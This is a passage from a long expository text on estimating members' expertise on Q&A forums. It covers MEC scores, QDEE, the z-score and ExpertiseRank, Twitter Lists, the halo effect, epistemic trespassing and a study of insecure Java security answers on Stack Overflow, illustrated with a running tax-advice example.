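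The average of 2.27 comes from the researchers' data on Stack Overflow questions about the programming language C# up to September 2013. The data included 472,860 questions and 1,071,750 answers from 117,113 people. Yang and colleagues called the roughly 15,000 people who had written at least ten answers on the topic "sparrows", and the 11,910 people with an MEC of at least 1 "owls". In their account, sparrows answer many easy questions to collect points, while owls answer when a question needs them.

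One of their examples is a question about the pitfalls of moving from C# to C++. Thirteen of its 14 answers came from very active users, but the top-ranked answer came from someone who had answered only two C# questions.

The researchers tested whether the usual measures identify owls by counting the owls among the top 10 per cent of sparrows on each of three measures.

| Measure used to choose the top sparrows | Share who were owls (per cent) |
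|---|---|
| Number of answers | 9.9 |
| Site-wide reputation score | 21.9 |
| z-score, which compares answers given with questions asked | 10.2 |

The 11,910 owls made up 10.2 per cent of everyone who had answered a C# question. Choosing the people with the most answers was therefore no better at finding owls than choosing answerers at random. Choosing by reputation did about twice as well as chance, but nearly four in five of the sparrows with the highest reputation scores did not meet the threshold.

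The comparison is slightly unfair to the sparrows because MEC doesn't include shrinkage. Someone whose only answer came first of three has an MEC of 1.32 and is an owl. Luck has much less effect on an average over 500 answers. Many owls probably passed the threshold on one or two answers, while active users had to pass it on their whole record. A fairer test would apply the same shrinkage to everyone or count only owls with at least ten answers.

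The number of answers is also an uncertain indicator of difficulty. The table shows how much one answer contributes to MEC when the average is 2.27.

| Rank of the answer | 1 answer | 3 answers | 6 answers | 14 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 1.32 | 2.64 | 6.17 |
| Second | – | 0.66 | 1.32 | 3.08 |
| Third | – | 0.44 | 0.88 | 2.06 |
| Sixth | – | – | 0.44 | 1.03 |

An author whose answers always ranked sixth out of 14 would count as an owl. An author who wrote the only answer to a question that nobody else could answer would score 0.44, the same as an author who ranked last among many. A question can also attract 14 answers because it is a matter of taste, such as which camera bag is best, or because many people have the same problem.

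The ranks come from votes, so MEC has the same flaws as votes, including the tendency of earlier votes to attract later ones. If the photographers vote Ana's wrong answer to the top of the tax thread and Ben's answer into third place, she scores 1.76 for that answer and he scores 0.59. MEC would then classify Ana as an owl on tax.

TU Delft's project page, *Crowdsourcing Knowledge Acceleration in the Case of Collaborative QA Systems*, compares the two groups on questions that both had answered. The owls' answers ranked higher on 69,000 questions and the sparrows' on 18,000. But the researchers had chosen the owls for their high ranks. A stronger test would pick the owls from one set of questions and compare the groups on another.

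The page also describes a version of the code that breaks ties between answers by ranking the person who registered earlier first. Ties are likely on a quiet forum, where most answers have one vote or none, so this rule would bring seniority back into a measure meant to exclude it. If the researchers gave tied answers the same rank, Ana would gain nothing from having joined before Ben.

Some of the evidence for MEC doesn't depend on ranks or answer counts. Owls answered questions that had taken longer to get an accepted answer, which is another sign of difficulty. They also became less active over time, while sparrows kept answering, perhaps because points motivated them more. To keep its most knowledgeable members, a site may need something other than points to hold their interest. It also needs sparrows, who answer many people's questions quickly.

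### Estimating difficulty and skill together

A better estimate of difficulty would also help with Ana and Ben. Suppose 90% of answers to questions like Ana's two are good, but only 50% of answers to questions like Ben's ten are. An average author would average 1.8 good answers to Ana's questions and five to Ben's. Ana exceeded that by 0.2 answers and Ben by four.

Judging skill by question difficulty is circular, because a question is hard if only skilled people can answer it, and people are skilled if they can answer hard questions. Rating players of competitive games involves the same problem, since a win shows more skill if the opponent was strong. Rating systems solve it by estimating everyone's strength at once. One such system, TrueSkill, estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. It raises the winner's estimate more for beating a strong opponent than for beating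 a weak one.

*QDEE* (Sun, Moosavi and colleagues, 2018) explains how other researchers adapted TrueSkill to question-and-answer sites by treating each question as a player. The person who wrote the best answer counts as beating the question, the asker and everyone else who answered. The question beats the asker, who could not solve it. The researchers do not assume that the other answerers beat the question, since they may have replied only because they happened to see it.

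QDEE, short for Question Difficulty and Expertise Estimation, represents these results as a graph, with an arrow from each loser to the winner. It then looks for a ranking in which every arrow points upwards. Real data nearly always contain contradictions, so the program chooses the ranking with the smallest total penalty. An arrow from u to v adds

penalty = max(r(u) − r(v) + 1, 0)

where r is the rank and a higher number means a higher rank. The penalty is zero if v ranks above u, one if they tie, and more the further v falls below u. Researchers who study social networks call the total "social agony".

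Suppose the asker in the tax thread chooses Ben's answer as the best. Arrows then run from the asker, Ana, Cleo and Dev to Ben, from the asker to the question, and from the question to Ben. The penalty is zero if the ranking puts the asker at 1, the question at 2, Ben at 3 and the other three authors anywhere below Ben.

Now suppose Ben asks which tripod to buy, and Ana gives the best answer. If the site puts both threads into one graph, an arrow runs from Ana to Ben, and two paths lead from Ben to Ana, one direct and one through the tripod question. No ranking agrees with every arrow, and every ranking with the smallest possible penalty, which is 3, places Ana above Ben. An asker who relied on such a ranking would take Ana's advice on tax over Ben's because she knows about tripods. Sun and colleagues avoid this by building a separate graph for each category of question.

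A single question supplies few arrows, so QDEE adds more by assuming that people's questions get harder as they learn. One Stack Overflow user asked in July 2013 how to add up a list in the programming language Python, and by November 2014 was asking about regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. Two Python experts independently ranked that user's five questions by difficulty, and both rankings matched the order in which the user had asked them. QDEE therefore draws an arrow from each question to any that the same person asked at least 30 days later.

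The researchers tested the difficulty estimates on Stack Overflow and the Japanese version of Yahoo! Answers. They assumed that, of two questions, the one with the larger reward from its asker was harder. Three subject experts checked a sample of the Stack Overflow questions and agreed with that order 98 per cent of the time. On average, the agony method put about 4 per cent more pairs in the right order than TrueSkill did. The two did about equally well on programming, but TrueSkill did much worse on subjects like travel and school, where many questions ask for opinions and the asker doesn't necessarily know less than the person who answers.

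They also tested MEC's assumption that the number of answers indicates a question's difficulty. The number of answers predicted difficulty better than chance, and better than the time a question waited for its first answer. The assumption is therefore reasonable across many questions, although it can be badly wrong for a single one.

The evidence for QDEE's estimates of skill is weaker. Sun and colleagues used them to choose up to 1,000 users who might be sent a new question, and counted a success if the eventual best answerer was on the list. Choosing users by reputation or by estimated skill alone was largely ineffective. The best method, which succeeded up to 45 per cent of the time, combined users who had answered similar questions with users who had answered questions of similar difficulty, then ranked them by skill and activity. But the test depends on who answers as well as on who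 knows the subject, so a method gets no credit for choosing an expert who doesn't answer.

### Which questions an author leaves alone

The questions users skip can also indicate their expertise. Aditya Pal and Joseph Konstan studied this on TurboTax Live, a community for tax questions. According to Posnett and colleagues, they found that experts favoured questions that did not yet have a useful answer, while other members tended to choose questions that had already received attention. Pal and Konstan could use this pattern to identify potential experts. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Reputation System and User Contributions*, describe the method as a probabilistic model of the bias in users' choices and report that the data included 100 users whose expertise had been labelled by hand.

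The pattern makes sense because Ben can recognize a correct answer and has little reason to repeat it. Ana can't tell whether a tax answer is right, so she may add her own experience to a thread that Ben would leave alone. For each of an author's answers, a program could check how many votes the existing answers had when the author posted. The method doesn't use votes on the new answer, so it can provide some evidence about an author whom few readers have noticed.

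A preference for unanswered questions doesn't prove knowledge, though. Sun and colleagues observe that, to gain points, active users sometimes post a quick answer to a question that has none. A program could tell these people from experts by how long the question had gone unanswered, since a question with no answer after a week is one that the fast answerers passed over.

### Who helps whom

Some forums have no votes, but every forum records who replied to whom. Zhang, Ackerman and Adamic (2007), in *Expertise Networks in Online Communities*, studied how much that record shows about members' knowledge. They used the Java Forum, where programmers asked general questions about Java, with 49,888 threads and 13,739 participants. The researchers drew a link from the person who started each thread to everyone who replied.

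The simplest measures count a person's replies or the number of different people the person has helped. The z-score also counts the questions the person asked, on the theory that people ask about what they don't know. Suppose someone has made n posts, a of them answers and q of them questions. If that person had tossed a coin each time to decide between asking and answering, the expected number of answers would be n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the person exceeds that:

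z = (a − n/2) / (√n/2) = (a − q) / √(a + q)

Ben has written ten tax answers and asked no tax questions, so his z-score is 3.2. If Ana has written two tax answers and asked one tax question, hers is 0.6. Her thousand answers across all subjects would give her a score of about 32, so the site has to count each subject separately here too.

The IBM survey showed that the theory about questions is only partly right. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues found that high-reputation Stack Overflow users asked two to three times as many questions per month as low-reputation users. The z-score can still work as long as knowledgeable people answer far more than they ask, but it would underrate an expert who mostly asks hard questions.

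A z-score is also the same whether someone helped beginners or professionals. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a version of PageRank, which they call ExpertiseRank. If user A has answered questions from users U₁ to Uₙ, then

ER(A) = (1 − d) + d × [ER(U₁)/C(U₁) + … + ER(Uₙ)/C(Uₙ)]

C(U) is the number of people who have helped U, so each person divides credit among all their helpers. The researchers set the damping factor, d, to 0.85. Without damping, credit could keep circulating within a group of people who answer one another.

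Suppose Ana and Ben have each helped two people with tax. Both helped the asker. Ana also helped a newcomer whom nobody else answered, and Ben also helped Ana. The asker and the newcomer have helped nobody, so each has a score of 0.15. Ana's score is 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15/2 + 0.15/1) = 0.34. Ben's is 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15/2 + 0.34/1) = 0.50. Ben scores higher because Ana, whom he helped, had helped others.

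To check these measures, the researchers randomly sampled 135 members who had posted at least ten times. Two outside Java experts read each member's posts and rated the member from 1 (newbie) to 5 (top Java expert). The researchers dropped ten members whose ratings differed by more than one level and one whom the raters could not judge. The two raters' scores for the remaining 124 had a rank correlation of about 0.8, so no automatic measure could be expected to agree with the raters much better than that.

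All the measures correlated fairly highly with the experts' ratings. The z-score did slightly better than the others, and ExpertiseRank did no better than the simple counts. This evidence is better than that of most studies in the field because the raters judged knowledge from what members had written, not from votes. But the study left out people with fewer than ten posts, so we can't tell from it how the measures would rate Dev.

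Zhang and colleagues attribute ExpertiseRank's disappointing result to how people behaved on the Java Forum. The most active helpers answered everyone, including beginners, so knowing whom someone had helped added little to knowing how many people they had helped.

They tested this explanation with simulated forums in which they had set each member's level of knowledge. In one, the most expert members were the most likely to answer any question, and ExpertiseRank had no advantage, as on the real forum. In another, people mostly answered questions from those who knew slightly less than they did, as busy professionals might within a company. ExpertiseRank and the z-score did best there. HITS, a related method that scores people highly if they help those whom many experts have helped, did worst. Beginners asked the most questions and got their help from members with middling knowledge, so HITS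 ranked those members as the top experts.

A link records that someone replied, not whether the reply was right. The researchers found little spam on the Java Forum, where few people had anything to sell, but a tax thread may attract people who do. If Cleo has answered 50 tax questions by recommending her scheme and has never asked one, her z-score is 7.1, more than twice Ben's.

When Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues applied PageRank to Stack Overflow, they found people who had exploited this weakness. Some accounts with a high PageRank but a reputation of 1, the lowest possible, belonged to spammers. A large gap between how often someone replies and how well readers receive the replies is therefore a useful warning, but it would not catch Cleo if readers found her answers convincing.

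### Labels that other people give

Votes and replies concern single posts, but members sometimes label an author as a whole. Twitter introduced Lists in late 2009 so that users could sort the accounts they follow into groups, such as "Tennis players", and read each group's posts separately. Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues (2012), in *Cognos*, realised that these lists also show what users think each account is about. Their search tool, Cognos, extracted topic words from the names and descriptions of the lists that included an account. It considered the 1.3 million accounts that appeared on at least ten lists.

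Twitter lists can identify specialists whom few people follow. Mark Sanderson, who chaired the programme committee of a leading conference on information retrieval, had 320 followers and appeared on only 12 lists. The words on those lists correctly placed him in information retrieval, search and machine learning. Other people's labels are also less likely to mislead by accident than a user's own description. A search for "astrophysicist" on Twitter's search tool returned the comedian Jimmy Fallon, who had jokingly used that word in his profile. The words on the lists that included him related to comedy and celebrities.

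In a test by Ghosh and colleagues, volunteers made 2,136 judgements of Cognos's results and rated the account relevant to the search in 78.7 per cent of them. On the 27 searches that volunteers had made more than once, they preferred Cognos on 12 and Twitter's own tool on 11, with four ties. However, some volunteers may have marked an account as irrelevant because they didn't recognise the name. For example, Werner Vogels, one of the main designers of Amazon's cloud computing services, got four votes for relevance to cloud computing and six against.

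Ranking by follower count would have produced different results. For the search "oil spill", an earlier research system that relied on posts and followers included *Time* magazine, with 3.2 million followers, and Reuters, with 1.5 million, in its top five accounts. Cognos's top five included the US Coast Guard, the National Ocean Service and a site devoted to energy, and none of the five had more than 38,000 followers.

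Cognos's first result for "oil spill", though, was BP America, part of the company whose well had caused the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP knew a great deal about the spill but also had a strong reason to play it down. Being on a list about a subject doesn't show that an account is honest about it, so Cleo could appear on many lists about tax.

Lists can be just as uninformative about knowledge. For "music", Cognos returned Katy Perry and Lady Gaga, whom most people would more readily call musicians than authorities on music. An account's place on a list about a subject shows that people associate it with that subject, which they do for performers and politicians as well as scholars.

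Follower counts mislead partly because audiences change as they grow. In *The Road to Popularity*, Grabowicz, Babaei and colleagues (2016) divided the followers of each of 1,000 Twitter accounts that appeared on lists into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. Judging by lists, followers in the latest group were less than a third as likely as those in the earliest to be experts themselves. The topics of the experts in the latest group also overlapped less with those of the account they followed.

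Part of the change happened because Twitter attracted a more casual public over time. To account for this, the researchers swapped each follower for a random user who had joined Twitter in the same year and followed another account. The share of experts fell less steeply among the swapped followers than among the real ones, and the swapped followers' match with the account's subjects did not fall at all. An account's audience therefore does become less expert as it grows, even apart from the change in Twitter's public. If Ana's photography account grew from 1,000 followers to 10,000, the number of knowledgeable people vouching for her would grow less than tenfold.

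Follower data can still be useful if the site considers who the followers are. Spasojevic and colleagues looked at the subjects associated with an account's followers. If many finance experts follow the investor Warren Buffett, he is probably an expert on finance, even if he doesn't post about it. Of the 37 signals combined in their Klout scores, this one and Twitter Lists were among the best predictors of how Klout's evaluators ranked people. But the evaluators agreed with one another more often (88 per cent of the time rather than 82) when one of the two people they were comparing was much better connected than the other, so fame may have influenced the rankings that Klout treated as the truth.

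In *What You Like*, Bhattacharya, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) separated fame from topical standing in a model of why people follow accounts. They used 18.1 million lists and counted an account as an expert on a topic if at least ten lists on that topic included it, which gave them 741,000 experts on 11,600 topics. In the model, a person either picks a topic and then an expert on it, with probability proportional to the number of lists on that topic that include the expert, or picks a famous account, with probability proportional to its follower count.

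Suppose a user is equally likely to do either, and the only topic that interests the user is cameras. Ana has 1 per cent of all list entries for cameras and 0.01 per cent of all followers. If the user follows Ana, the probability that an interest in cameras explains it is

0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.99

A film star who collects cameras might have 0.1 per cent of the list entries and 2 per cent of the followers. The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.05. Nearly all of the star's followers are interested in the films, so their number is not evidence that the star knows about cameras.

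People can also manipulate lists. Ghosh and colleagues found little sign of this, but warned that attackers could easily create fake lists to mislabel an account. They suggested considering the list makers' reputations. That would work against crude spam, but a site would have to decide which kind of reputation to use, because using general popularity would again let the photographers decide who counts as a tax expert.

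According to MPI-SWS's *Cognos Whom-To-Follow*, the tool no longer works because Twitter has restricted free data collection since 2023. A forum has its own data, so it would not have this problem. It could let members file authors under subjects for their own use, much as they bookmark posts, and count how many had filed Ben under tax. A minimum of ten lists would be too high for a small forum, where perhaps three members have ever needed an accountant. Lowering the minimum to three would give Ben his label, but Cleo could get the same label by opening three accounts and filing herself under tax from each.

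## How far a good record on one subject carries over to another

When the forum counted good answers, Ana's estimate for tax started at 0.6, the share of all tax answers that readers found good. That starting point leaves out her thousand or so answers about photography, 90 per cent of which readers liked. Someone who has followed Ana for years could reasonably object that she should start higher than a stranger.

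Suppose the site agrees and starts her at her own 0.9. With a prior weight of 10, she begins with nine imaginary good tax answers and one bad one. Her two real tax answers, which other photographers voted up, then bring her to (9 + 2)/12, or 0.92, instead of 0.67. Ben stays at 0.75 and drops to second place, although there is no new evidence about what either of them knows about tax.

The starting estimate also affects how quickly the site can correct a mistaken one. Suppose a moderator checks Ana's two answers against the tax office's guidance and marks both as wrong. If she started at 0.6, her estimate falls to 0.50. If she started at 0.9, it falls only to 0.75, level with Ben. From 0.9, it would take five wrong answers in a row to bring her down to a stranger's starting estimate.

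### Choosing a share between none and all

The site can carry over a share, c, of Ana's lead in photography, from 0 (ignoring her photography record) to 1 (copying it). Assuming that 0.6 is also the average for photography answers, her lead there is 0.3 and her starting estimate for tax is 0.6 + 0.3c.

| Share carried over (c) | Starting estimate | After two answers that readers liked | After two answers marked wrong |
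|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Ana ranks above Ben if more than a third of her lead carries over (c > 1/3).

A site can estimate c from members who have answered many questions on both subjects. If members' true rates of good answers vary as much in photography as in tax, c equals the correlation between the two rates. The observed correlation will be lower because luck affects each member's results. With a prior weight of 10 and 20 answers per member on each subject, it will be 20/(20 + 10), or two thirds, of the true correlation, so an observed correlation of 0.2 implies a c of about 0.3.

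This estimate has two weaknesses. Members with 20 tax answers are mostly people who had reason to think they knew tax, so they may be a poor guide to Ana, who has written two. The rates also come from votes, which clear writers and writers whom readers already admire will collect on both subjects whether or not their answers are right.

### The halo effect

Psychologists call that last tendency the halo effect. A good general impression of someone raises people's ratings of that person's separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after studying how army officers rated the men under them. In one set of ratings, physique correlated at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to be real, and concluded that the officers' overall opinion of each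 man influenced every rating.

Thorndike had no independent measure of the men's qualities, so strong men might really have been somewhat better leaders. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in an experiment, *The Halo Effect* (1977). Each of 118 students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent and was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. The students also denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings.

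The experiment tested likeability, not expertise, so it is only indirect evidence about Ana. But if readers vote for her tax answers partly because they like her answers about lenses, an estimate of c based on votes will reflect this halo effect as well as her knowledge. Hiding authors' names until readers have voted would remove much of the effect.

### Specialists and generalists on Stack Overflow

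If skill at answering questions carried over completely, people who answered on many subjects would do as well as people who kept to a few. Livan, Pappalardo and Mantegna (2022), in *Quantifying the relationship between specialisation and reputation in an online platform*, compared the two kinds of user on Stack Overflow from 2009 to 2019. They measured specialisation with the Herfindahl index, which economists use for the concentration of markets:

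H = Σ (w/s)²

Here w is the number of a user's answers under one tag, s is the user's total over all tags, and the sum runs over the tags. Someone with 20 answers, all under one tag, has an H of 1. Someone who spreads 20 answers evenly over five tags has an H of 5 × 0.2², or 0.2.

For each year, the researchers took users with at least ten posts and estimated π, the probability that a user had at least one accepted answer that year:

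log[π/(1 − π)] = β₀ + β₁ log n + β₂ log t + β₃H + β₄D

The number of answers is n and the number of tags is t. D is the number of answers minus the number of questions, divided by their sum, so it is 1 for someone who only answers and −1 for someone who only asks.

In the tables of the 2021 preprint by Livan, Pappalardo and Mantegna, specialisation had the largest coefficient in ten of the eleven years. That coefficient peaked at 3.67 in 2010 and had fallen to 2.48 by 2018. In 2019 the coefficient for the number of answers was slightly larger, at 2.44 against 2.23 for specialisation. From 2014 onwards, users who spread their answers over more tags were less likely to have an answer accepted, other things being equal.

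However, the size of a coefficient depends on the units, and H runs only from 0 to 1, while the number of answers has no upper limit. If the logarithms are natural, raising H from 0.2 to 0.4 in 2018 multiplied the odds of having an accepted answer by about 1.6, while doubling the number of answers multiplied them by nearly five. Part of the second effect arises because users who post more answers have more chances to have one accepted. Specialisation clearly matters in these data, but the coefficients don't show that it is the leading predictor.

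An accepted answer is not necessarily correct. Livan and colleagues write that acceptance rewards speed as well as competence, and cite research showing that the order of the answers and the space they take up on the screen influence askers. A specialist who watches one tag all day will see new questions early and may have answers accepted just because they were fast.

Specialisation did not predict whether a user's posts attracted votes. The researchers suggest that post quality may vary for reasons specific to each user. The result may instead come from faulty data, because the preprint's tables list 97 per cent of the 2019 users as having no votes on their answers, which is surprisingly high for people who posted at least ten times in a year.

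The study is also limited for the tax thread because H doesn't record what a user specialises in. If the forum has one tag for photography and one for tax, Ana's H is 0.996, which makes her an extreme specialist. The model would correctly predict that she has an accepted answer somewhere, but it has no term for a specialist answering outside her speciality.

### Experts with beginners' questions

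*Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow*, by Baltes, Treude and Robillard (2019), contains some evidence about people who do move between subjects. To learn why users link to official documentation, the researchers compared three groups of 100 threads for questions about programming Android phones. One group had links to documentation, one had only other links and one had no links.

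Askers whose questions attracted links to Android's reference documentation had a median reputation of 1,063.5, compared with 86 for other askers. When the researchers examined the first group by hand, they found that many were experts in another subject, often iOS, the system on Apple's phones. They conclude that reputation may be a poor stand-in for general programming knowledge, though other researchers had used it as one.

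Baltes and colleagues don't report how many of the askers were outsiders, and the gap in points might also arise because experienced users write clearer questions, which are easier to answer with a precise reference. Still, the example is useful because the two subjects are so close. Both involve writing phone apps, yet people who could answer questions about one were asking questions about the other.

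### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) that experts should usually lower their confidence when they leave their own field. He begins with the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. When medical researchers tested the doses and found that they did not work as he had said, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

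The argument runs as follows.

1. An expert in a field has enough of its evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence.
2. Many questions call for evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" questions.
3. An expert who answers such a question without the other field's evidence or skills has not reached the answer in a reliable or responsible way.
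4. An expert who realises this has a reason to be less confident, unless there is good reason to think that the gap does no harm in this case.
5. Good reasons of that kind are rare.

Experts should therefore usually either learn the other field or keep their confident answers to questions inside their own.

The deduction question fits the description because it depends on how much of the asker's photography is paid work, which Ana can judge well, and on how the law treats that share, which she can't. She could still give a conditional answer. If the law counts only paid work, she might say, a spare camera body that you carry to weddings is for paid work. Ballantyne treats conditional claims like this as part of an expert's own field.

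Most of the dispute is over the fifth premise. An expert might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology, but outsiders are often wrong about which fields are worthless. An expert might also say that the evidence from their own field settles the matter. Ana's reply that nobody has ever objected is a weak argument of this kind if the tax office checks few returns. Ballantyne expects one of the most common defences to be that the expert's skills transfer, and answers that a good record in their own field doesn't establish this. For example, a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it needs to show this by playing some.

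Ballantyne advises experts to be less confident when they trespass on subjects outside their field. Ana is unlikely to follow this advice, because people who know little about a subject tend not to notice how little they know. The asker can apply Ballantyne's reasoning to Ana, but Ballantyne leaves open how much less confident a trespasser should be. The argument therefore supports a c below 1 but doesn't show whether c is above or below 1/3.

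### Neighbouring fields and useful outsiders

Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, thinks Ballantyne draws the boundaries between fields too sharply. Fields overlap, and some lie wholly inside others, so competence in one can include some competence in another. Watson thinks an expert's authority extends into another field as far as the two overlap. An experienced estate agent has seen many mortgages and may be right to point out a mistake in the lender's documents. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the legal definition of brain death, but not about how to set a ventilator.

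On this account, c depends on the pair of subjects. It might be 0.7 from bookkeeping to tax, 0.5 from lenses to lighting, and almost zero from lenses to tax. A site with enough data could estimate it separately for each pair. This does not change the judgment of Ana, since knowing about cameras gives her none of an accountant's training, even though the question mentions a camera.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing where the overlap between two subjects ends. Watson's example of a trespasser is Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist whose fraudulent 1998 paper linked a childhood vaccine to autism. Gastroenterology probably overlaps somewhat with immunology. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices who try to choose between experts by weighing things such as the experts' financial interests are doing something close to trespassing themselves, because they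 can't reliably judge those things either. The asker has the same difficulty judging how close two subjects are, which is a reason to prefer a measured c to her own guess.

Outsiders can also solve problems that specialists cannot. Watson describes how InnoCentive, a company started by the drug maker Eli Lilly, let anyone try 21 problems that Lilly's chemists could not solve. Outsiders solved just over a third of them, and one solver was a lawyer who specialised in chemical patents. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post critical of Ballantyne, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. On a forum, members define them by choosing tags, so an accountant could keep others out by tagging every question about money as tax.

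InnoCentive's results support letting Ana post, but they don't support believing her because of her record. Reviewers judged each proposed solution on its quality, regardless of who sent it. The asker can't judge Ana's answer that way, which is why she has to consider its author.

### Saying "this is not my field"

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that experts should say when a remark is outside their field if their audience might mistake it for expert testimony. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, accepts that this may be enough in a television interview but argues that it is not enough in court.

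Satta's main example is Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat on a guard in 1988. A jury convicted him of attempted murder, which under Texas law required an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV. The prosecution's expert witnesses on HIV included a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had read about AIDS on her own. Both testified that spitting could transmit the virus. An appeal court upheld the conviction on the ground that the jury had chosen to believe such witnesses.

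Satta thinks a disclaimer would not have solved the problem. Jurors who sit through hours of testimony may forget the disclaimer, but they will remember that the court presented the witness as an expert. The court's decision to let an expert speak also suggests that the testimony deserves deference, whatever the witness says about it.

Reputation scores raise the same difficulty. If Ana writes "I'm no accountant, but you can deduct all of it", her 40,000 points still appear beside the sentence. Unlike a witness, a site can change the label beside a person's name. Showing "2 answers on tax" next to Ana's name in tax threads would disclose her limited record on the subject, even when she doesn't realise she needs a disclaimer.

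### Is any skill general?

Ballantyne reviews a century of experiments on whether people can use what they learned in one setting in another. In a 1941 study, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target. The researchers had explained to some of them how water bends light, and these boys needed fewer shots to hit the target when it moved to a new depth. That change was small and the same principle applied. People often fail to apply what they learned when the change is larger. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper in a classroom.

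Samuel Wineburg's study is the most useful of these for estimating c. He asked historians and secondary-school pupils to explain a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best. Historians of other periods did worse than the specialists, so not all of their skill carried over, but they did better than the pupils because they too asked who had written each document and why.

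People can also carry over a habit to a subject where it doesn't fit. Experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one who answered 36 explained that you add in problems like this. Ana's answer is a little like that. She shares what has always worked for her, which is good practice when the subject is lenses, because a bad method shows in the picture.

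The best evidence for a general skill comes from forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had made predictions about politics and economics over nearly twenty years. They were about as accurate outside their own specialities as inside them. Tetlock later ran a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies, with questions that ranged from elections to exchange rates. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70 per cent of the top 2 per cent of forecasters were still in that group a year later, on new questions, which is a higher share than luck alone could produce.

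Tetlock's specialists had no advantage in their own fields largely because specialised knowledge was of little help in predicting events years ahead. The answer to a tax question is in the rules, and an accountant knows where to find it, so Tetlock's result does not show that Ana's c for tax is close to 1. The tournament is closer to what the asker needs, but its forecasters did the same kind of task on every question, put a probability on each answer and learned afterwards whether they had been right. Forum members rarely have such uniform tasks, give probabilities or get that feedback.

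If a general skill matters on a forum, it is probably taking care before answering. A site could look for it in the answers that authors write outside their main subject. If a member has written 500 answers about lenses and 40 about insurance, printers and travel, the 40 are better evidence of how good a first answer on tax will be, because they show how the member does on unfamiliar subjects. If moderators have checked those 40 and found 34 right, the member could fairly start with a rating above the average for tax. Ana's only answers outside her main subject are the two on tax, and both were wrong.

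## Do votes, acceptance and reputation track correctness?

Ana's two tax answers counted as good until a moderator compared them with the tax office's guidance. Forums rarely check answers this way, so a site can collect votes for years without anyone knowing whether they track correctness. Researchers have checked samples of posts, most often in programming, where anyone who knows the rules can verify even old answers.

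### Java security answers checked by hand

The fullest comparison is *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which studied Stack Overflow answers with Java code for tasks such as encrypting data or connecting safely to a server. A program found 25,855 pieces of code that probably used a security library. To have few enough to read, the researchers kept only the 8,690 that closely resembled at least one other piece. They read them all and discarded those unrelated to security, which left code from 1,429 answers.

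They judged the code by rules from earlier security research. The table gives the main ones, with the share of answers of each kind that broke a rule.

| Kind of code | What made it insecure | Insecure answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to a server (SSL/TLS) | accepting any server name or certificate, ignoring certificate errors, or using an outdated version or cipher | 70 |
| Generating random numbers | a predictable generator, or a fixed starting value | 48 |
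| Encrypting with one shared key | an outdated cipher, or a key written into the program | 46 |
| Hashing, which turns data into a short fingerprint | the outdated functions MD5 or SHA-1 for signatures or passwords | 29 |
| Encrypting with a public and a private key | a key that is too short | 6 |

An answer counted as insecure if any of its code broke a rule, and as secure if it used a security library and broke no rules. By that standard, 644 of the 1,429 answers (45 per cent) were insecure. The researchers then compared the two groups on the signs a visitor to the site might use to judge an answer.

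| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 785 | 644 |
| Average score (upvotes minus downvotes) | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average points of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Share accepted by the asker (per cent) | 38 | 37 |

Answers with insecure code had a higher average score, but a test of whether one group tended to rank higher by score found no significant difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular answers can raise an average without changing the typical answer. For example, nine answers that score 5 and one that scores 95 average 14. So scores would not have helped a reader choose the more secure of two typical answers.

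Acceptance was just as uninformative. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (44.6 per cent) were insecure, compared with 405 (45.4 per cent) of the 893 that askers had not accepted.

Users who posted secure answers had significantly more points than those who posted insecure ones, but the effect was negligible (Cliff's delta = 0.07). If you picked one secure and one insecure answer at random, the user who posted the secure one would have more points about 53.5 per cent of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

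The gap was wider at the top of the scale. Users with at least 20,000 points, whom Stack Overflow calls "trusted users", wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those (34 per cent) were insecure, compared with 573 of the other 1,221 (47 per cent). A difference of 13 percentage points is larger than luck would usually produce in samples of this size. It may partly reflect which questions trusted users chose to answer, since the kind of code mattered far more than the user's points. Among answers about connecting to a server, users who wrote insecure answers had slightly more points than those who wrote secure ones.

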